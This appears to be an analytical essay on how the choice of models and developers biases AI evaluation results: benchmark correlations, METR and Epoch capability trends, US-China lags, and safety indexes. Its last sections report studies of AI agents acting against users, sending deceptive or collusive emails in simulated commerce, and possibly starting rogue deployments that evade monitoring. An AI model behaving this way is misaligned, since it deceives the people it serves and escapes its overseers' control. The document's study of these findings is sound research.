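The correlation between two tests can fall when only leading models are compared, even if neither test changes. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.90 across a broad set of models, and scores on the second have a standard deviation of 10 points. Ability, as measured by the first test, accounts for 9 points of this, and everything else for about 4.4. (The two combine as squares, so they don't add up to 10.) If the spread of ability among leading models is 40% as large, the 9 points shrink to 3.6, but the 4.4 points of other variation remain. The correlation is then 3.6 / √(3.6² + 4.4²), or about 0.64.

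| Spread of ability, compared with all models | If r is 0.90 over all models | If r is 0.70 over all models |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The formula assumes that the same straight-line relationship, and the same amount of scatter around the line, hold throughout the range. This assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose there are equal numbers of old models, which average 20 on each of two tests, and new models, which average 80 on each. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. The correlation across all the models is still 0.90, because the new models score higher on both tests. Among the new models alone, the correlation is zero, but the formula would predict about 0.55.

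A low correlation among leading models is therefore weak evidence that two tests measure different things. The evidence is stronger if the correlation is clearly lower than the formula predicts from the full range of models. But with eight models, an observed correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.93, so a study of a few leading models can rarely show that the correlation is lower than predicted.

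A high correlation between two tests is more impressive among leading models than across all models, because a wide spread of ability can't have produced it. It is good evidence that the tests will rank current leading models in a similar order, which may be all a buyer needs. But the correlation could be inflated if several of those models are versions of one model, or if both tests use the same AI judge. Even without those problems, two skills can improve together because developers train for both, and the tests could still disagree about a model trained for only one.

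Adding older and smaller models to the validation is usually cheap, and it gives the full-range figure that the formula needs. These models are less useful when adversarial filtering has made the test so hard that they all score near zero or chance, because their ranking is then mostly luck.

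## How the choice of models changes trends and estimated gaps

A frontier trend is a line fitted to the best results over time, and people use it to judge how fast AI is improving. To draw one, an evaluator tests a set of models, orders them by release date, keeps each model that beat all earlier ones, and fits a line to their results. An untested model can't set a record, so the choice of models affects both the slope of the line and estimates of how many months one group of developers is behind another.

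### How omissions bend the line

Some measures, such as METR's time horizon, grow by multiplication. The line then goes through the logarithms of the records, and its slope gives a doubling time. Between two records,

doubling time = months between them / log₂(later record / earlier record)

Suppose the records are 60 minutes at month 0, 120 at month 6 and 240 at month 12. The doubling time is 6 months. If nobody tests the 240-minute model, and the best model tested at month 12 reaches only 170 minutes, the formula gives 12 / log₂(170/60), or about 8 months. Fitting a line to the logarithms of all three times gives the same result, because the middle point doesn't affect the slope when the dates are evenly spaced.

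Where the missing model falls in the sequence matters a great deal:

| Models used | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|
| All three record-holders | 6.0 |
| Last one untested, best substitute reaches 170 | 8.0 |
| Middle one untested, best substitute reaches 85 | 6.0 |
| First one untested, best substitute reaches 42 | 4.8 |
| All three, plus the 170-minute model at month 12 | 6.9 |
| All three, but an unreleased model reaches 340 at month 12 | 4.8 |

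A gap at the end makes progress look slower, and a gap at the start makes it look faster. A gap in the middle only lowers the line. In the fifth row, the evaluator keeps a near-leader as well as the leader, but only at the last date, so the line flattens. Keeping near-leaders is reasonable if the aim is to follow the leading group, but the rule has to be the same at every date.

Noise causes the opposite error. Suppose three models at month 12 all have a true horizon of 240 minutes, and each measurement is typically off by half a doubling. The highest of the three measurements will be about 0.42 doublings too high on average, just as the best score among several private variants is inflated. The record becomes about 320 minutes and the estimated doubling time about 5 months. If every date had three equally good models, all the records would be inflated by the same amount on average and the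 slope would be right. But an evaluator who tests one strong model in the first year and ten in the third will tend to find some acceleration even if there was none.

A record also never falls, so if a lucky measurement sets it at 320 minutes, a later model that really reaches 300 does not affect the trend.

### METR's doubling times

METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that the time horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. The data file that METR published with a report on Chinese models in mid-2025 shows its rule for choosing points. The file flags 12 of 22 models as state of the art, exactly those whose estimates exceed those of every earlier model. Some of these estimates are only slightly higher than earlier ones. GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes (interval 4.4 to 18.1), compared with 8.6 (4.3 to 16.3) for a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

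In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave new estimates based on the enlarged set of tasks:

| Records from | 2025 version, days to double | 2026 version, days to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 (162 to 223) | 197 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The top right figure combines old and new estimates. METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because retesting them would have needed large changes to the scaffold. Other models were no longer available. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the number of record-holders fell from 17 to 11.

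So both the models and the tasks had changed, and either might explain why the trend since 2023 became steeper. METR attributes this to the change in tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR's comparison includes both old and new estimates for six record-holders since 2023. A line through the old estimates gives a doubling time of about 172 days, and a line through the new ones gives about 137. The doubling time therefore falls by 35 days even when the models stay the same, almost exactly the change in METR's own fit, so the smaller set of models seems to have made little difference. METR had also switched to new software for running the tests, but it compared the two systems on the same tasks and found that the switch explained only a small part of the change.

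METR calculates the intervals in the table by resampling tasks and runs, so they show how much the estimate might vary with other tasks. They don't account for the possibility that METR didn't test the best model of a given month.

This matters more for the latest part of the trend. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, and that the doubling time fitted to the period since 2023 was then about 129 days (104 to 158). According to a METR progress report (2026), even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated by then. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Metavert notes that its table of METR's results was still missing every newer frontier model in October. The 129-day estimate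 is therefore decent evidence about progress up to early 2026, but very weak evidence about the months since.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, an independent test that applies METR's idea to a machine-learning benchmark, found a doubling time of 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8) between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, close to METR's 131 days (4.3 months). The estimated time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 differ much more, at 38 hours on WeirdML and 12 hours on METR's tasks. Changing the tasks can evidently change the estimated horizons a lot without much effect on how fast they grow.

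### The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI tracks record-holders separately for each group. There are 13 among reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and ten among the others, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Every model released after GPT-4.5 counts as a reasoning model, so the comparison is largely between an earlier period and a later one.

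Epoch AI publishes the scores, which makes it possible to refit the lines with some models removed. In the table below, the next-best models take over any vacant records, and all other scores stay as they were:

| Records used | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, all 13 | 14.2 |
| Reasoning, without Claude Fable 5 | 14.0 |
| Reasoning, without OpenAI's five "Pro" models | 13.2 |
| Non-reasoning, all ten | 6.4 |
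| Non-reasoning, without the March 2023 version of GPT-4 | 9.5 |

The reasoning trend hardly changes without its newest record-holder, or without the Pro models, which an evaluator might plausibly have skipped to save money. The earlier trend depends heavily on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 126.2 (interval 120.8 to 130.1) and came almost a year before the next record. Without that model, the earlier trend starts with the June 2023 version, which scored 121.9, and rises about 50% faster. Progress in the later period is then 1.5 times as fast as in the earlier one, instead of 2.2 times.

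An earlier analysis by Epoch AI covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It tracked a single record across all of them and fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that held it. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year (6 to 11) to 15.5 (13 to 18), and the best-fitting date for the bend was April 2024. Epoch AI had relaxed its usual rules to include some models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores. Excluding them did not substantially change its conclusions.

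Epoch AI calculated the intervals by resampling the dataset and identifying the record-holders again in each sample, so the intervals reflect some of the chance involved in which models the dataset includes. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, which includes both 1.5 and 2.2. Progress therefore got faster, but the claim that its pace more than doubled is unreliable.

A fit like this also leaves out the months in which no model sets a record. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and no later model in the September data beat it, although Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points. The fitted line therefore ends at Fable's release. Extended to 13 August, it predicts 164.5, two points above the best actual score. That score is still within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, so the shortfall isn't evidence of a slowdown, but a real slowdown would start the same way.

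Trends for a single developer rest on fewer models, so the choice of models affects them much more. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted a trend for each major company in July 2026. Anthropic's models were improving by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and by 18.1 without it, the steepest trend in either case. Mythos Preview had no score on Epoch AI's index, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with an interval from 158 to 166. This one restricted model, with an estimated score, accounts for more than a quarter of Anthropic's slope.

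### Turning a gap into months

Estimates of how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, or Chinese models behind American ones, usually look backwards. They take the best model on the trailing side and ask when the leading side first did as well. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) writes this as

gap = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model had at least the same score.

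Open and closed models rarely have the same score, so the estimated gap depends on how the evaluator handles scores that fall between two models. Suppose an open model released today scores 100, and closed models scored 98 eight months ago and 103 five months ago. The formula gives a gap of 5 months because it uses the first closed model that scores at least as high as the open one. Using the last closed model that scored lower gives 8 months, and drawing a straight line between the two closed models gives 6.8 months. scaling01 reports the range between the estimates from the two closed models. It also compares trend lines fitted separately to open and closed models, which reduces the effect of when individual models were released but can hide a sudden jump in scores.

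The estimated lag also depends on the day the evaluator measures it. If the trailing side releases a model and then nothing for three months, its lag grows by three months. The lag is therefore lowest on release day, and an average over all days will be higher.

In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated the lag of open-weight models as a daily average, with a generous rule for ties. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent record-holder that was not significantly better. The open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of resamples of the benchmark scores. The average lag was four months. With the same models and tests, it would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

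### Who stood for each side

METR's mid-2025 report covered six models, four from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. METR ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and concluded that mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. The best of the six was DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025, with a time horizon of 31 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 29 minutes in October 2024, and o1 39 minutes that December. Interpolating between those two models puts R1-0528 just under 7 months behind.

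The estimated lag is very uncertain. R1-0528's interval runs from 13 to 64 minutes, so it could be level with the Claude of June 2024, the Claude of February 2025, or anything in between, which means a lag of 3 to 11 months. METR also spent only about one working day per model on getting good performance out of it, less than for some earlier models, which may have exaggerated the gap. The Qwen models dated from 2024 and did much worse, so the finding about mid-2025 is really about DeepSeek.

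In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the most capable models of any kind by an average of three months since January 2023. It has separately estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The two estimates are compatible because Meta's Llama models are both open-weight and American, so they were in the trailing group in the first comparison and the leading group in the second. In July 2024, for example, Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 on the current index, while the best Chinese model, Qwen2-72B, scored 125.3. Conversely, Qwen3-Max is Chinese but not open-weight. By early 2026, Chinese developers made the leading open-weight models, such as Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, so the two comparisons had become nearly the same.

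CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose one Chinese model at a time. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. It placed 35 models on one scale using results from 16 benchmarks, and drew a trend line for each country's publicly released models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July and found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In the July version, a model belongs to the frontier if it beat every earlier model from its own country, and the trend lines start with o1. The American models tested included Mythos Preview.

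Other people have used Artificial Analysis's index to calculate lags between models. yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. scaling01 found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index, where it scored just above Claude Opus 4.8 and just below Claude Fable 5. The fitted trend lines gave a lag of 2.9 months.

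### The same model on different tests

These estimates differ in their models, their tests and their arithmetic all at once. The cleanest way to isolate the tests is to follow one model through several of them, and GLM-5.2 has enough results for this. The last row interpolates between scores in Epoch AI's September data:

| Test | Closed models it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmarks reported by its developer, Z.ai | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6 to 2 |
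| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| 70 tests of narrow cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI's overall scale | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| A simulated attack on a company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 7.4 |

*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the two cyber results, which come from the UK AI Security Institute. The open model is GLM-5.2 in every row, so the choice of open model can't explain any of the spread. The closed models and the rules for matching them varied, which might shift the estimated gap in a row by a month or two. Most of the spread therefore comes from differences between the tests.

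CAISI made a similar comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own tests it was eight months behind. (DeepSeek was more modest than its table. Its technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the US think tank CFR.)

CAISI's results show that the extra months come from benchmarks outside mathematics. V4 Pro slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, and 46% to 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a partly private reasoning test. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

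One explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI considers this plausible and warns that its own estimate may therefore be too small. CAISI's comparison doesn't prove it, since the private tests also involve different skills from the mathematics tests. The software results are stronger evidence because both tests cover the same field. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on PortBench.

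The two indexes differ most on Kimi K3, which scaling01 put 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch index and less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. The fitted lines also lead to opposite forecasts, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on one index and never on the other. scaling01 prefers the Epoch index, partly because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The Artificial Analysis estimate may be more useful to someone buying a model for that kind of work.

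### Different models on the same test

Holding the test fixed and changing the model isolates the other effect. All the lags below come from the same September scores on the Epoch index, with the same interpolation:

| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | Score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 7.4 |
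| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.9 |

Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days apart, but choosing one over the other to represent China changes the estimated lag by three months. Their scores differ by less than two points and their intervals overlap, so even a small difference in score can change the lag by months. CAISI described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated to date, but a Chinese model it had not evaluated could have been more capable.

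Changing both the model and the test can make a gap seem to narrow more than it did, as happened with Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) compared CAISI's April estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek with Kimi K3's rank above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's text leaderboard, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. On a single index, Moonshot made a real gain, but the lead did not collapse. The gap narrowed from 6.0 months for the best of the April models to 4.9 months for K3.

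K3 was also well behind the strongest American models in tests of cyber skills. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of 32 on average on the simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3's position on UK AISI and CAISI's overall cyber scale has an unusually wide interval because it rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks, while the other models had results on several.

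The same approach makes METR's older finding comparable with the newer ones. R1-0528 was just under 7 months behind on METR's tasks and 5.7 months behind on the Epoch index. Kimi K3 is 4.9 months behind on that index, which is only slightly less, so there is little sign there that the gap between the best Chinese and American models changed much in the year between the two. The drop from METR's seven months to Epoch AI's headline figure of four comes mostly from a change in how the gap is calculated.

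Cyber skills may be an exception. Clark reports that the UK institute measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's own cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind. The two estimates use different models and tests, so comparing them can't show whether the gap widened again.

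### What an unreleased model would change

Adding a stronger model to the leading side often leaves a backward-looking lag unchanged. scaling01 points out that Mythos Preview made no difference to Kimi K3's lag, because K3 was far below it. The lag changes only if the added model reached the trailing model's level before any public model did. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Counting it from that day would lengthen K3's lag by nine days, because it would replace GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, as the first American model above K3.

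A gap in points responds much more strongly, because it uses the leader's score. A forward-looking lag, the time the trailing side will need to match today's best model, does too. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. That lag is about twice K3's backward-looking lag, and it would be longer if the target were a better internal model. Epoch AI gives unreleased models as a second reason its estimate may be too small.

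## What can be concluded when a developer is left out

An evaluator can correct a trend line or an estimated lag once the missing model has a score. Claims about how AI developers behave are harder to correct, because a developer that stays out of a safety comparison may never supply a result. Such comparisons still often end with a general claim about "AI companies" or "frontier models".

The usual objection to these statements is selection bias. The argument has three premises:

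1. The claim is about a wider group than the developers tested.
2. Some of that group went untested.
3. Whether a developer was tested is related to how well it did, or would have done.

If all three hold, the average for the tested developers will tend to differ from the average for the whole group:

average of tested − average of all = share untested × (average of tested − average of untested)

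Suppose an evaluator checks seven of ten developers for some safety practice and six pass, which is 86%. If only one of the other three would pass, the true rate for all ten is 70%. The 86% figure is then about 16 points too high, which is the share of developers left out times the difference between the two groups' pass rates, or 0.3 × (86 − 33).

### Where the argument can fail

A claim can be limited to the developers tested. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what it calls "nine leading AI companies" against absolute standards, so leaving out a tenth doesn't bias those nine grades. But few readers want to know about only nine companies, and some evaluators aim to draw conclusions beyond the developers they test. METR (2025), for example, set out to judge whether the "frontier AI industry in aggregate" poses a significant risk of losing control of AI.

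The missing developers may also be too small to affect the conclusion. If the claim is about how common something is in the answers people get from AI, an untested developer that supplies 1% of those answers can't change the overall rate by more than one percentage point. But if the claim is about catastrophic risk, that developer might matter more than all the others combined.

Critics often assume that developers whose models are tested tend to do better than those left out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much each one discloses about its main model. Seven developers submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. The seven averaged about 54 points and the six about 25. If the index had included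 only the seven that submitted reports, its average would have been about 54 instead of 41.

Taking part probably raised some of those scores, because a company that writes its own report can disclose facts in it for the first time. The pattern also has exceptions. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, but the other four volunteers averaged less than 37. Anthropic submitted nothing and scored higher than any of those four.

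The Future of Life Institute's index shows a similar pattern. Five of its nine companies answered a survey about their safety practices, and those five took the top five places. They averaged 1.83 out of 4.3, and the other four averaged 0.58. The method accounts for some of this gap too, because answering the survey is one of the index's 37 indicators and the graders have less evidence about companies that don't answer.

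Leaving out a developer can be harmless even when all three premises hold. If the evaluator wants to know the most that AI can do on some task, and the omitted models are weaker at it than the best model tested, leaving them out doesn't change the answer, even if it biases the average. But the evaluator needs a reason to think the omitted models are weaker at that particular task, and a low general score isn't enough for a specialised biology model.

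### Three kinds of missing result

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data according to what explains the gaps.

A result is "missing completely at random" if its absence has nothing to do with the developer. An evaluator who can afford only seven tests might draw seven of the ten names from a hat, or a network failure might delete three results. In either case, the average of the remaining seven differs from the average of all ten only by chance. This is rare in AI evaluation because people usually have reasons for choosing which developers to test.

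The name "missing at random" is confusing, because it covers gaps that are related to the results as long as known features explain the relation. Suppose four of the ten developers are large and six are small. The evaluator tests all four large ones, which pass, but has time for only three of the small ones, of which two pass. The raw rate is 86%, but large developers are overrepresented. Counting each group in its true proportion gives

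(4 × 100% + 6 × 67%) / 10 = 80%

The correction works if the untested small developers resemble the tested ones. If the evaluator had tested no small developers, it would have no results on which to base the correction.

A result is "missing not at random" if its absence depends on the result itself, even among developers with the same recorded characteristics. The clearest AI example would be a developer that withdraws because it expects a bad result. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI that companies use internally, each participant could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. There is no evidence that any company did. But if one had left because it expected a bad result, adjusting for its size or country would not have corrected the average.

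An evaluator usually can't tell from the available results which kind of gap is present, because the results that would settle it are missing. Knowing why each developer is absent helps much more.

### Which way the error goes

A developer can be absent from a comparison without having anything to hide. A cautious developer may refuse access because it worries about leaks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A careless developer may be absent because nobody asked it to take part. Leaving out a developer therefore makes the field look worse than it is if that developer is cautious, and better if it is careless.

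The reasons developers give for not taking part may reveal little about how they would have scored. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers, ten of which were not included in the index. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, yet the three highest scorers all focus on business customers.

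The tested rate can be wrong by much more in one direction than in the other. In the example with ten developers, if all three absent developers are cautious and would pass, the true rate is 90% and the tested rate of 86% is 4 points too low. If all three are careless and would fail, the true rate is 60% and the tested rate is 26 points too high.

### Working out the range

Those two extremes are worst-case bounds. They require no assumption about why anyone is missing:

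lowest possible rate = passes / all developers

highest possible rate = (passes + untested developers) / all developers

With six passes, three untested developers and ten in all, the rate lies between 60% and 90%. Extra information or assumptions narrow this range:

| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Range for all ten |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the three untested developers | 60% to 90% |
| One of the three would fail | 60% to 80% |
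| One would fail and another would pass | 70% to 80% |
| The three pass no more often than the seven | 60% to 80% |
| The evaluator drew the seven by lot | 70% to 90%, with a small risk of error |

An evaluator might learn that one developer would fail from that developer's own published results, if the test was the same. The assumption that the three pass no more often than the seven is a judgement, and it would be wrong if they were all cautious developers who refused access. (It limits them to two passes, since three out of three would be higher than 86%.)

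Drawing lots helps because it makes some results unlikely. If only six of the ten developers would pass, the evaluator would have to draw all six to get the observed six passes among seven developers. That happens in 4 of the 120 possible draws, or about 3%. Rejecting possibilities with less than a 5% chance of producing the observed result leaves a pass rate of 70% to 90% among all ten developers.

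A wide range can still support a useful claim. Here we can be certain that most of the ten developers pass, because the lowest possible rate is 60%, but we can't tell whether at least 80% do. The range also depends heavily on how many developers the claim covers. If there were 100 developers instead of ten, the same seven results would leave a range of 6% to 99%.

The same method works for average scores. The 13 developers in the transparency index averaged 40.7 out of 100. If the other ten that the researchers contacted could have scored anything from 0 to 100, the average for all 23 is between 23 and 66. The six developers that submitted no report but were scored anyway got between 14 and 46 points. If the absent ten would also have scored in that range, the average for all 23 is between 29 and 43. Under that assumption, it is fairly safe to say that the 23 developers disclose, on average,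 less than half of what the index asks for.

### The AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index graded these nine companies. The scores are averages of the grades from a panel of seven outside experts, in which 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D:

| Company | Region | Answered the survey? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US* | Yes | 2.01 |
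| Meta | US | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Europe | No | 0.33 |

(*Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.)

The Future of Life Institute selected companies using Arena's leaderboard of 11 April 2026 and evidence that they were still investing in frontier systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in research. DeepSeek's V4 came out after the cut-off.

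The institute published the date, an archived copy of the leaderboard and its reason for keeping DeepSeek, which is more than most evaluators publish. However, its section on company selection doesn't list the companies it considered and rejected. Microsoft, Amazon and Moonshot are absent. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 nine days after the cut-off, and by September that model scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

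One of the index's main findings is that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", because the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. One failing company in each region is enough to show that the problem exists in all three, and the regional requirement ensured that the index assessed at least one company from each. The failures are weak evidence of how common the problem is in each region, since they are one of five US companies, one of three Chinese companies and the only European company.

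The claim that no company scored above a C+ is also correct for the nine companies. It would be much riskier as a claim about the whole industry, because a single omitted company with a B would refute it. The safety index doesn't cover IBM, which scored 95 on the transparency index, more than twice Anthropic's score. Transparency is only one part of safety, and IBM doesn't make the most capable models, so the institute had a good reason to leave it out. But that choice limits the claim to leading AI companies.

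News coverage broadened the claim. The headline of AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) covers the whole industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that "the world's largest AI companies" had weakened key commitments. That wording is closer to the evidence, but the index describes weakened pledges to pause development only at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Four of the other five companies had published no safety framework.

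### The transparency index

Wan and colleagues looked for companies with prominent models and variety in business, type of model and country. They excluded universities, non-profits and companies that had released no model in 2025. Seven companies submitted reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers added Anthropic and xAI because of their position at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba to represent China, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image models.

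They also wrote to ten other developers and named nine of them. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Stability AI did not reply, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. With this information, readers can work out the range for all 23 developers, which few other safety comparisons allow.

Stanford's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), said that AI companies "now average just 40 out of 100" and described "industry-wide deficiencies". The average was 58 in 2024, but all 14 developers in that year's index had submitted reports. The developers that submitted reports in 2025 averaged about 54, so most of the apparent fall comes from including six that didn't.

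Part of the decline came from companies whose own scores fell, including Meta (by 29 points), Mistral (37) and OpenAI (14). The paper lists six companies whose scores fell, by an average of 15.5 points, but the list omits any company that improved. IBM took part in both years and must have gained at least 10 points, because no company scored above 85 in 2024. The researchers had also made the test harder, leaving only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. The index is strong evidence that these 13 companies disclosed little in 2025, but weak evidence that the industry had become less open since 2024.

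### Studies of how models behave

Researchers who study models' behaviour can usually buy access, so they rarely need the developer's cooperation, but they still have to choose which models to test. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents act against their users' interests, covers ten "frontier models": four from OpenAI, two each from Google and Anthropic, and one each from DeepSeek and xAI. The setup section lists them without giving a selection rule. *AM-Bench* includes no models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, and its DeepSeek model is R1, although V4 Pro had been available since April.

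Four of those ten models are OpenAI's, including the small GPT-5.4 nano, so their average would be a poor estimate for frontier models in general. The study also compared each model with itself under different conditions. Models usually misbehaved most when they faced a threat and had an opportunity to act on it, and almost never when both were absent. Leaving out a developer is less likely to make this finding misleading, because the pattern appeared in every model family tested, though a model from an absent developer could still be an exception.

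*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours and notes that three or four models per provider are too few for strong conclusions about providers. For privacy protection, scores ranged from 1.22 for Mistral Large to 5.00 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with an average of 2.56. Leaving out Mistral Large would raise the average by only 0.06 but could shrink the range considerably. Claims about the best and worst models therefore depend much more on which models are included than claims about the average do.

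Sometimes the choice of version matters more than the choice of developer. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counted how often AI agents running simulated businesses sent emails that were deceptive, manipulative or collusive:

| Family | Versions tested | Average rate | Standard deviation between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.24% | 12.67 points |
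| OpenAI | 3 | 11.19% | 12.82 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.86% | 4.62 points |

The average standard deviation between versions in a family was 10.04 points, more than four times the standard deviation between the three family averages (2.17). The study concludes that these rates do not depend mainly on the developer.

That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because averages of several versions vary less than single versions do. If all 12 versions came from one population with a standard deviation of 10 points, averages of four would differ by about 5 points by chance. The differences between families were smaller than that, so the study found no sign that the developer matters. It can't rule out that xAI or a Chinese developer would have been very different. But a study that tests one Claude model and reports the result as "Anthropic's rate" could easily be further from the truth than one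 that leaves out Google.

### When the developer has a say

When a developer lets evaluators study its internal models, the terms affect what readers can conclude. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

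Because participants could leave silently, readers know that four companies finished but not how many started. Nobody outside the study can calculate worst-case bounds without that number. For example, if all four finishers met some standard, the rate among all starters would be 100% with four starters but could be as low as 67% with six.

The study concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. Leaving out a company doesn't change the finding that a rogue deployment was plausible somewhere, but the limit on robustness might not hold at the missing company. Agents could find it easier to evade a developer with slightly weaker models but much worse monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) places the plausible danger at "AI companies",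 which is fair if readers take it to mean some companies.

Vetoes can distort a collection of reviews even if each published review is honest. Suppose an evaluator reviews ten companies and five of the reviews are favourable. If three companies veto their critical reviews, readers see seven reviews, of which five (71%) are favourable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. The disclosure reassures readers about this review, but they can't learn from it how many reviews under similar terms were never published.

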